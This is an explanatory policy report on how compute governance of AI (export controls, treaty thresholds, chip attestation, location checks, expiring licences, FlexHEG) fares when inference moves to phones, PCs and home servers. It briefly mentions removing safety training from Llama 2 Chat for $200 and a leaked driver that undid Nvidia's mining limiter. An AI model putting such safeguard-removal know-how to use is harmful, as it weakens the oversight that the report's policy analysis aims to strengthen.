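# Compute governance when AI inference moves from data centres to edge devices

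## What compute governance relies on, and what local inference changes

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence by tracking, allocating or restricting access to compute, the processing power and hardware needed to train and run AI models. Governments already do this. In October 2022 the United States prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and American and British programmes give academic researchers time on public supercomputers. The approach developed around large data centres, where a few companies keep most of the world's AI chips. Trained models now also run on edge devices, small computers near their users such as phones, laptops, cars, cameras and home PCs, where regulators have much less ability to oversee their use.

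### Training, inference and weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Developers feed the model large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the outputs are good enough. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer, which anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do.

A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but people ask for a great many answers. Estimates of how AI compute is divided between training and inference differ. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that inference used a third of AI compute in 2023 and half in 2025, and forecasts two-thirds for 2026. The estimates may differ because Amazon's covers a single cloud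 provider and Deloitte's covers the whole industry. On either estimate, inference is now the larger share.

Some developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers who publish weights can no longer monitor how people use the model and have little power to intervene or revoke access.

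Solaiman's group distinguishes local hosting, where a downloaded model runs on hardware the user holds, from "self-hosting", which can also mean renting a machine in someone else's data centre. The difference matters a lot for oversight, because a cloud company can cut off a machine it rents out, whatever model the customer has loaded. In local inference, the user holds the hardware and no outside provider handles the requests, so there is no cloud company that can cut off access.

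### Four properties and three uses

The case for governing AI through compute rests on hardware being physical, while the other things a developer needs, such as data, algorithms and trained models, are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make hardware governable.

The compute used to train leading AI models is detectable because training one takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and need power and cooling to match. One estimate puts the number of data centres in the largest class at only about 140 in 2023. Detection still has limits, because an operator could hide a site underground or inside a factory, and a satellite photograph does not show which programs run inside a building.

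Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two people cannot use the same processing capacity at the same moment, but they can both use copies of the same file. Exclusion works poorly for ideas, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, so lawmakers can write numerical thresholds into rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a training-compute threshold, requiring developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

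Lastly, the supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. A rule that applies to a few firms therefore covers most of the world's supply.

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties. Visibility is knowing who develops and runs advanced AI, for instance through a registry of chips or know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. Allocation is changing who gets compute, as when a government pays for academics to use it. Enforcement is responding to violations. For example, a cloud provider might shut down an offending system, or chips might have a physical limit on how many can work together. The researchers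 call their policy ideas exploratory and disagree about which would be desirable.

In the paper, "AI chips" are high-end chips for data centres, and the properties weaken at different rates as the hardware shrinks. A laptop running an open-weight model looks like any other laptop from outside. Its owner can keep other people off the chip, but nobody can keep the owner off it without seizing the machine. The manufacturer publishes the chip's speed, but no one can add up the operations that millions of such chips perform in private. Concentration probably weakens least, since the processors in phones and PCs also come from a few advanced factories. But it gives governments leverage over chips only before they are sold, and according to Deloitte, people bought hundreds of millions of PCs and smartphones with AI-accelerating circuits in 2025 alone.

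Sastry and colleagues foresaw much of this. They expected smartphone chips to handle a large amount of inference, but not to be suitable for training or running the most powerful models, and they doubted that any single actor could control most of these chips. They also conceded that compute governance works less well on small deployments, especially when the weights are freely available, because one user needs far less compute to run a model than its developer needed to train it. They therefore proposed regulating development, before copies spread, and advised governments to leave small-scale compute alone to limit the damage to privacy and other values.

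So the gap is partly deliberate. Its safety depends on what small devices can do, which has changed since February 2024. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared models that fit on local hardware with much larger ones on single questions without follow-up. The local models did at least as well on 23.2% of questions in 2023 and on 71.3% in 2025.

### Who can see and stop a model in five settings

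Where a model runs settles three practical matters: who holds the weights, who sees the requests, and who could stop the model.

| Setting | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who could stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model in a data centre | The developer or its cloud host | The company that runs the service | That company, or the operator of the data centre |
| A company's own server | The company | The company's administrators | The company |
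| A PC or consumer graphics card | The user | The user | The user |
| A phone or embedded device | The device stores a copy; its maker manages a built-in model, the user a downloaded one | Nobody outside the device, unless software passes the request to a server | The maker, by software update, if the model is built in; otherwise the user |
| A decentralised inference network | The members, perhaps with a part each | Possibly the members whose machines process them | No single member; each can withdraw only its own machine |

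In a decentralised network, many separately owned machines together run one model over the internet. The table's entries for this case are based on how such networks work in principle. A particular network might have a coordinator who can see or stop more than the table indicates.

Company servers get less attention than phones but can run much stronger models. To run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, a firm needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Solaiman and colleagues price at about $200,000 before the cost of the servers around them. The 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold for computing clusters of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Eight H100s perform roughly 10<sup>16</sup>, thousands of times less, so the firm would not have reached the threshold even though it uses the same chips as a data centre, bought from the same concentrated supply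 chain.

The boundary between a phone and a PC is also less firm than the table suggests. ケータイ Watch's *iPhoneから自宅パソコンの高性能AIを使ってみる、スマホの限界を超える活用術* (2026), a column on a Japanese phone-news site, describes using an iPhone to reach a more capable model on a home PC, after an earlier setup that ran a local model on a Pixel 8a. The iPhone setup looks like a cloud service to the user, except that the user owns the server.

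### Built-in models and models that users run themselves

Two models on the same phone can be under very different control. In June 2026 Apple announced two models that run on its devices, one with 3 billion parameters (another word for weights) and one with 20 billion that activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. *Apple's third-generation Foundation Models explained* (Mendes, 2026) reports that they belong to a family of five, and that other members run in the cloud, including one on Nvidia chips in Google's servers. The on-device models are vendor-managed edge AI, because Apple picks the model, writes the software around it and can replace either with an update. Apple also decides which features send data elsewhere. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that in July Apple added a popup for features that use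 Google's cloud.

An iPhone owner can also load models that Apple neither chooses nor updates. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* measures small models from Alibaba, Google, IBM and others on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra. The models run in llama.cpp, a free program for running downloaded models, after quantisation, which reduces memory use by storing each weight in fewer bits (here four or fewer). Solaiman and colleagues list the advantages for the user: privacy, unrestricted modification, and a version that stays the same because it doesn't depend on anyone else. That independence also lets a malicious user alter the model and produce harmful material unmonitored.

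A government that wants Apple's built-in model changed can approach Apple. For a model that users run themselves, it would have to approach each user, or whoever published the weights or distributes the software.

Even when a model is built into a device, its vendor sees less of how it is used than a cloud provider would. A phone maker can withdraw a model through an update without knowing what anyone has asked it, since requests processed on the phone need not reach the company. The commentator profserious argues in *Beyond the Cloud* that edge computing generally may make it easier to comply with data rules, but that it complicates auditing and fragments responsibility when the computing sits in buildings, vehicles and supply chains.

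### Why inference is moving

Privacy is one motive for local inference, since a phone that can transcribe a conversation itself need not send the recording to a server. In *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, Mitchell (2026) reported from Computex in Taipei and Apple's developer conference that summer that companies expect more of the routine, sensitive and time-critical work to happen near the user, with cloud AI continuing alongside. Apple's popup is a small sign of how much the distinction between device and cloud matters commercially.

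Speed matters most where a model controls something physical. profserious gives the example of an electricity substation, where models monitor load, transformer temperature and switching for signs of failure. A response from a distant server may come too late to prevent a cascading failure, or may not come at all if an attack has cut the connection. Delay is a milder problem in consumer products. Desert Ant Labs, a European company, introduced 18 small models for audio, images and text in its September 2026 launch post, *On-device intelligence for every product*. The company says they answer in milliseconds and can run on a five-year-old phone.

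The company also advertises that its models cost nothing to run. This is true for the app developer, who pays no fee per request, but the phone's owner supplies the hardware and the battery. TechInsights' *Dell Technology World 2026* (2026) reports a claim from Dell's conference that enterprises may cut costs by 87% if they run AI agents in-house. Dell sells the servers, so this is best read as a favourable case. Saad-Falcon and colleagues give a more careful estimate for a system that sends each question to a local model if one can handle it and to the cloud otherwise. In their simulation, this cut energy, compute and cost by 60 to 80%. The savings depend on sorting the questions well, although a sorter that was right 80% of the time still captured about four-fifths of the possible savings.

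Offline use also serves people who cannot easily rely on the cloud. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reports in its article *Looking beyond the cloud* that Africa has 18% of the world's people and under 1% of its data-centre capacity. It also lists blackouts, slow connections and cloud bills in dollars among the obstacles. Miranda, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality at the Edge*, add that 12 of the 21 countries with more than 100 living languages have low or lower-middle incomes, and conclude that these countries need models that run entirely on the device. Tiny Aya, one such model released in 2026, has 3.35 billion parameters and covers 70 languages. It is less clear whether such deployments pay for themselves, and GSMA, which favours them, acknowledges that evidence on their economics is still limited.

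### Why much of it stays in data centres

Deloitte predicted that almost all AI computing in 2026 would take place in large data centres or on companies' own high-end servers, and that spending on AI data centres would reach $400 billion to $450 billion that year. It reasoned that the accelerators in phones and PCs can handle a one-step task such as summarising an email. A model that reasons at length before answering may use more than 100 times as much compute.

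This is a forecast, and it measures computation rather than the number of requests. A phone that summarises emails all day adds very little to the world's total computation. Data centres could therefore keep nearly all the computing even if many individual uses moved to edge devices. The number of uses may matter more to a regulator who worries about what people do with AI.

Data centres are also more efficient than local devices. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran identical models on both and found that data-centre chips delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt. They tested one request at a time, but commercial services process many together, so the real gap is probably wider.

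Limited memory also makes it hard for phones to run models, and not only the largest ones. *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a blog post by an engineer who builds models for phones, notes that memory has become so expensive that Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less of it than the Pixel 10 Pro. A company that wants to keep its best weights secret also has little reason to put them on a customer's machine, and the strongest commercial models remain available only through their developers' services or cloud partners. Training is not making a comparable move to phones and laptops.

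### Where oversight could rest

There are four main views about how governments should respond. Some people would keep oversight on data centres because they expect the most dangerous capabilities to continue to depend on them. Others would build controls into chips and devices, so that the hardware reports on or limits its use wherever it ends up. A third group would control model weights before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A fourth group considers computing power the wrong target and would write rules for uses and harms, whatever machine the model runs on.

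The choice between them depends largely on five questions. How capable a model can a small device run? How much can people do, harmful or otherwise, without a data centre? Can export controls reach small devices? What can anyone still monitor and audit once requests stay on the user's hardware? And can anyone shut down a model that is running on many devices?

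## The view that oversight should stay on data centres

People who would keep oversight on data centres accept that capable models will run in people's homes, but think regulators can mostly leave home use alone. They expect the gravest dangers to appear first in models that only a few organisations can afford to train, and they think monitoring everyone's devices would do more harm than good.

### Why regulators might leave small devices alone

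Sastry and colleagues argue that phones are poorly suited to the most powerful models, because those models need many chips joined by very fast connections and enough network capacity to serve their users. Phone chips also belong to so many different people that nobody is in a position to direct them.

Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced. A regulator who watches only these chips therefore leaves nearly everyone else's computing alone. The researchers also estimate that renting enough compute for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost at least $100 million in early 2024, far more than individuals and university labs could afford.

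Privacy is a further reason for restraint. People use computers in so much of their lives that a government that monitors computation can learn a great deal about them. Sastry and colleagues also regard compute controls as a blunt tool, because they take effect before anyone has done anything wrong. They would reserve these controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards. Spam written with a model on a laptop does not cause harm on that scale, and ordinary law can deal with it.

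### Governing a moving frontier

In *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept the objection that a laptop will eventually do what takes a data centre today, but think governance can still work. More efficient methods let small actors train better models, but they usually make the largest training runs more productive too. Whoever has the most compute therefore stays ahead, and can use the stronger models to build countermeasures against the weaker ones. On this argument, an international scheme has to govern only the frontier as it moves, and does not have to keep a fixed level of capability out of everyone's reach for good.

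The argument depends on frontier training staying in data centres. Aarne and Petrie consider it "unlikely to ever be feasible" to train a very powerful model across a large number of home computers. They measure "very powerful" against the state of the art at the time, so their prediction would still hold if home computers trained a model as good as today's best. They give no calculation to support it. Sastry and colleagues were more cautious. In early 2024 they called massively decentralised training infeasible, but they knew of no fundamental reason why gaming processors could not be linked to do it.

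Gaming hardware is the hardest case for this view. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that Nvidia's best gaming processors are not dramatically weaker for AI than its data-centre chips, and are arguably better value. They would still exempt gaming processors if reasonable efforts were made to make them less useful for large-scale computing and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. They expect that intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would quickly notice a state or major company using consumer chips on a large scale. They add that nobody could realistically recall the processors already sold, so limits on new sales would do little to hinder a malicious user.

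### The access effect and the performance effect

The moving-frontier argument draws on a model by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They start from the amount of money *i* that a developer spends on training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, which they write as *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*). The quality of the algorithms then determines what performance *p* the developer gets from those operations:

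*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Both functions improve over time. Training a program to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two trends that Pilz and colleagues cite account for nearly all of this drop. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the number needed for that accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months, which would reduce $1,000 to roughly $6 over four years.

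As costs fall, more actors can afford a given level of performance (the access effect). The same amount of money also buys more performance, including for those who already spend the most (the performance effect).

To see how the two work together, suppose that a dangerous capability, X, would cost $10 billion to train today, and that costs fall tenfold every two years. Suppose also that a leading laboratory spends $1 billion on each model, a mid-sized company $10 million and a hobbyist $10,000.

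| Year | Cost of training a model with X | Who can now afford it | The laboratory's budget as a multiple of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | Nobody | 0.1 |
| 2 | $1 billion | The laboratory | 1 |
| 6 | $10 million | The company | 100 |
| 12 | $10,000 | The hobbyist | 100,000 |

The laboratory has X four years before the company and ten years before the hobbyist. When the company catches up, the laboratory can already afford a training run a hundred times larger than X requires. The length of each lead in years is the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which costs fall each year. If costs fell tenfold every year, both leads would be half as long.

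Like Pilz and colleagues' own illustration, the example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people use only models they have trained themselves. The first two assumptions probably understate the laboratory's lead, because the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others and can keep their discoveries private. The third is much less safe, because anyone can use a model whose weights are public.

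The table also measures money rather than usefulness. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger budget now adds almost no accuracy. Once leaders approach such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so everyone else catches up. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects something similar for AI in general. It argues that each extra dollar spent on training brings less improvement, so "meek" models trained on modest budgets will approach the best ones.

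Experiments on the question are small so far. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested two groups of methods on small language models: those that help at any size and those that help mainly in large models. Combined, the methods in the first group were equivalent to up to 3.5 times as much compute. The second group made the smallest models worse, and its results improved as the models grew, but only enough to match the baseline. This pattern is what one would expect if some discoveries favour the largest developers, but the models tested were much smaller than those in which the advantage should appear.

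### How draft agreements treat small clusters

Two detailed proposals for international agreements leave small amounts of compute unmonitored, but they draw the line in very different places.

The stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

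A firm that runs Llama 3.1 405B on a single server with eight H100s would therefore fall below the limit, while three such servers in one building would exceed it. Chips in different places also count as one cluster if they work on a task together, so the limit would formally cover a large decentralised inference network. Inspectors would still have to find the network.

Scher and colleagues chose the number partly by calculating how long training would take. Sixteen H100s, working at half their theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers, perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the threshold for requiring approval, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the threshold for a ban. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a training run that requires approval, but a banned run would be impractically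 slow.

The drafters also considered how easily sites could be detected. They expect that governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. As a precedent, they cite the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. They call their numbers best guesses and say the limit might have to fall to eight H100s.

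The draft is weaker on models that already exist. It accepts that nobody can prevent people from using weights already released, and would instead cap further training of older models at 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The draft estimates that an unmonitored cluster would reach that cap in about ten weeks. Slow hardware therefore offers little protection, and the treaty would have to depend on legal prohibitions, informants and intelligence work.

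A larger problem is that training a model to a given capability takes less compute over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. To cover the same capabilities, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Their plan therefore relies on restricting what AI researchers may study and publish about more efficient training, so that governments can leave small computers alone.

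*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) sets a far higher threshold, considering only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It suggests that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical. Checking smaller activities could mean intruding on consumer hardware. It would also require more precise methods, because inspectors who rely on random samples may be unable to tell a small violation from statistical noise. The paper avoids defining "large-scale" by today's leading chips, since hardware that only industry can afford now may be ordinary consumer equipment later.

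The two proposals differ because they have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress, so they have to detect fairly small training runs. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They want to use verification to monitor models at or near the frontier, so that governments can understand new capabilities and use them defensively before they spread.

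### When someone copies the weights

The argument so far is mostly about training, and it does not apply to inference. However closely a training cluster is inspected, the trained model is a file that other people can copy to machines nobody inspects.

This is why Sastry and colleagues want governments to regulate development before copies spread. They add that regulators would find it extremely difficult to tell which computers were running a copy, and that criminals or hostile states might steal weights that a developer meant to keep private. These are good reasons to act early, but they also mean that oversight of data centres achieves much less once the weights have been released or stolen.

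In the example above, the hobbyist had to wait until year 12 to train a model with X. If the laboratory publishes its weights in year 2, the hobbyist only has to wait until the model can run on $10,000 of equipment. The laboratory's large training budget then gives no protection, because the hobbyist benefits from it too.

Theft is a similar weakness. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker would have to compromise many chips to break rules on training, whereas compromising one device might be enough to extract a powerful model. Their exemption for gaming processors depends on preventing such theft. They concede that malicious users could run and fine-tune models on these processors (fine-tuning is a short additional round of training), but expect secure chips to prevent those users from obtaining the weights of powerful models. Secure chips do not help when the developer has published the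 weights. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used one graphics processor and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

Oversight of data centres still helps against misuse that requires many copies of a model, such as a very large disinformation campaign, because the owner of a large cluster can run far more copies at once than the owner of a PC. It helps much less if a few answers are enough, as they might be for someone designing a pathogen. Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether frontier AI must be deployed at scale to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that if a model could cause catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously pose that problem for their treaty, but warned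 that monitoring would become harder the longer capabilities advanced.

### Whether a lead time is enough

Defenders of the data-centre view can reply that society needs only enough warning before a capability reaches small devices, not a way to keep it off them forever. The strongest models are too large for a phone when they first appear, even if their developers publish them, so some time passes before consumer hardware can run anything comparable.

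Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors a critical period. In this period, governments could require developers to test their models and share the results. They could also tighten control over the other things an attacker needs, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Developers could use their stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before people with weaker models exploit them. Even if the weaker models become nearly as capable, the owner of a large data centre can run many more copies of its model for defence.

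Using more capable models for defence seems most promising in cybersecurity, where defenders can repair the flaws they find. But Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI systems can already attack critical infrastructure and defenders have not yet finished securing it. The approach is weaker for biology, since a performance lead helps little if attack is much easier than defence. In the 2025 version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model.

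The warning may also come too late, because developers may overlook a dangerous capability until the public has the model. If the public has the weights, much of the critical period may already be over. Companies may have little incentive to build defences unless governments pay for them. Some defences would also be intrusive. Pilz and colleagues note that protecting people from AI manipulation might involve monitoring private communications. A government that exempts personal devices to protect privacy could therefore end up reading private messages to deal with how people use AI on those devices.

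So the lead time is enough only if defenders can prepare before the capability reaches ordinary hardware, which will vary from one danger to another. Pilz and colleagues write that if AI enabled individuals to cause significant harm, both compute oversight and defensive measures might prove inadequate. Governments might then need ways to stop such models from being developed or spread, including moratoria on particular areas of research.

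## The view that controls should be built into chips and devices

Even a copied model must run on a chip, and only a few companies design and make advanced chips. Some researchers would therefore rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features that report on a chip's use or limit what the chip can do.

For local inference, it matters a great deal whether a chip only reports how it is used or also limits that use. A hospital that has to show an inspector which model it runs could use a chip that only reports. Someone who asks a laptop a question at home has no inspector to satisfy, and the laptop can answer without reporting anything. To govern private use, a chip would have to slow down or stop unless it had permission to continue, which is a much larger step technically and politically.

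Policy papers often treat such features as ready to use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared 20 proposed mechanisms with the engineering literature and rated each on a four-point scale. Mechanisms rated "currently deployable" have at least a working prototype, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and chip companies may have got further in private. None of the mechanisms that Ansari rates as currently deployable, such as export controls, power monitoring and data-centre inspections, needs a new chip feature.

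### Secure boot and attestation

The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip at the factory. The device starts through a process called secure boot, in which a small program that nobody can alter checks that the manufacturer signed the next piece of software before running it. That software checks the piece after it, and so on.

Attestation lets an outsider confirm that a device started with approved software. As the device starts, it records a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The outsider sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The signature shows that the reply came from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that the reply isn't a copy of an earlier one. The outsider then compares the hashes with those of approved software.

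Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip already has these features, and phones and PCs have much of the same technology. A typical phone uses secure boot, which stops an altered operating system from starting, and most recent PCs contain a security chip that can attest to how they started. But this attestation normally stops at the operating system and does not show which model an app has loaded. PC owners can also usually switch off secure boot.

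A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the processor, could attest to which model is running and hide the model's weights from the machine's owner. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that isolation is necessary because the weights have to be decrypted somewhere; computing on encrypted weights is still too slow for AI inference. Researchers have designed ways to protect weights on a user's own device. One design, DistilLock, runs a developer's secret model in a TEE and sends most of the heavy computation, in scrambled form, to the device's ordinary graphics processor.

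Ansari nonetheless rates TEEs as requiring R&D for governance. Attackers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's early version, and researchers are still finding flaws in the TEEs that use Arm's TrustZone, a design common in phones. Ansari also noted in April 2026 that Nvidia's version did not yet cover work spread across several chips. This is a serious limitation for training but matters less at home, where a model usually runs on one graphics card. A TEE, like any secure chip, also cannot protect weights that are already public, which is a bigger problem for local inference.

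### Location from signal delay

A chip can help to prove where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the distance *d* to the chip can be at most

*d* = *ct* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, for example, so a chip that someone has smuggled to Shenzhen cannot answer a server in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds. Slow equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. Servers in other directions narrow the area down. The method depends on the key staying secret, since an attacker who extracted it could put it in another device close to the server.

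Ansari considers a software version near-term but says a tamper-resistant hardware version requires R&D. Ansari cites one estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100's secure hardware could already answer the challenges.

Location checks based on connection delay suit data centres better than homes. A connection that adds 50 milliseconds of delay adds 7,500 kilometres to the possible distance, and an offline device cannot respond. A regulator who knows where a laptop is also may not know which model it runs. Location checks can help governments find smuggled chips, but they do little about misuse of legally bought devices.

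### Chip location rules in Congress

American law may soon require some form of location check. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop AI chip smuggling. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress is on track to pass the legislation within days. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers.

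The Chip Security Act would not necessarily make chips signal their location. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported products, and the department could choose from about four options (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). One is an exchange of signals with a trusted server, and another is a periodic inspection of the buyer's site. Rehman objects that buyers who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

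Consumer devices would mostly fall outside these rules. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), defines the products it covers by the export-control codes for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. The March version applies only to products exported or transferred abroad. If the final text keeps these definitions, it will not apply to ordinary phones and laptops, or to any graphics card sold to an American in the United States. The most powerful gaming cards may exceed the export thresholds, and the act would then cover them when they are sold abroad.

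Chip companies have given conflicting accounts of whether they could comply. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

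### Licences that expire

A chip could also be designed to stop working unless someone keeps renewing its licence. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Every block has an allowance that falls as the chip computes. To top it up, the block generates a random number, and a licensing authority signs a licence that contains this number and a new allowance. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits. An old licence can't be reused because it contains a different random number. If the allowance reaches zero, the block switches off its circuitry and the chip stops working properly.

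Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once designers add protection against physical attacks.

The research institute RAND describes a milder version, in which an unlicensed chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed. The chip could check a licence by itself, so it would not need a constant internet connection. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks extra processor features. Expiring licences to compute do not yet exist on data-centre chips, PCs or phones, and Ansari rates them as requiring R&D. The H100 counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and they are not secure against the chip's owner.

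In June 2026 the machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch reportedly suggested that hardware makers limit performance for uncontrolled inference. To do this on a consumer device, the chip would have to distinguish inference from games, video editing and everything else that uses the same circuits. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but it did so in data centres whose users were not trying to hide the training. Limiting all heavy computation would remove the need to recognise inference, but would also slow a great deal of legitimate academic and business work.

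Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it programmed some gaming cards to slow down if they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one of them.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining these functions in one sealed unit called FlexHEG. The unit would contain the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" that handles everything passing between the chip and the outside world. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a circuit would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The design keeps this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

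The software on the guarantee processor would determine how much control the unit exercised. The unit might only supply evidence, for example by combining records from many chips to prove that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the run's exact size. Or it might also enforce rules, such as blocking a chip that cannot show it is near a trusted server. The chip's owner or a group of governments could set the rules. To keep them current, the unit could stop working unless the owner installed an update every three months or so.

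The use most relevant to inference is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. A developer would encrypt a model's weights so that only approved units could decrypt them, and those units would run the model only with its safeguards in place. The user's requests would stay private, and the user could not copy the model. Developers might then be more willing to put their best models on customers' machines. As with TEEs, this would work only for weights the developer had kept secret.

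Nobody has built a FlexHEG unit and tested it against physical attacks. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated their rules can be.

Aarne and Petrie would probably keep their exemption for gaming processors even if small amounts of compute turned out to be dangerous, partly because most of their mechanisms against malicious use would not suit consumer chips well. As a cheaper option, they suggest encouraging manufacturers to make most consumer AI chips more like games consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary software. A small tax on general-purpose chips might be enough encouragement.

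| Mechanism | What the chip needs | Data-centre chips today | PCs and phones today | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and attestation | A factory-set key and signed software | Available on Nvidia's H100 | Common for the operating system, but not for AI models | Near-term using commercial hardware; requires R&D to withstand determined attackers |
| Location from signal delay | A protected key and a network connection | The H100 has suitable hardware | Many have secure hardware that might be adapted | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
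| Expiring licences | A protected allowance and circuits that slow or stop the chip | No | No | Requires R&D; remote disablement is also politically speculative |
| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure | No | No, and its designers would probably exempt them | Requires R&D |

Most of this work concerns training. Ansari found almost no published research on hardware mechanisms for governing inference, although Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture might eventually help monitor it on edge devices.

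### Open weights on attested hardware

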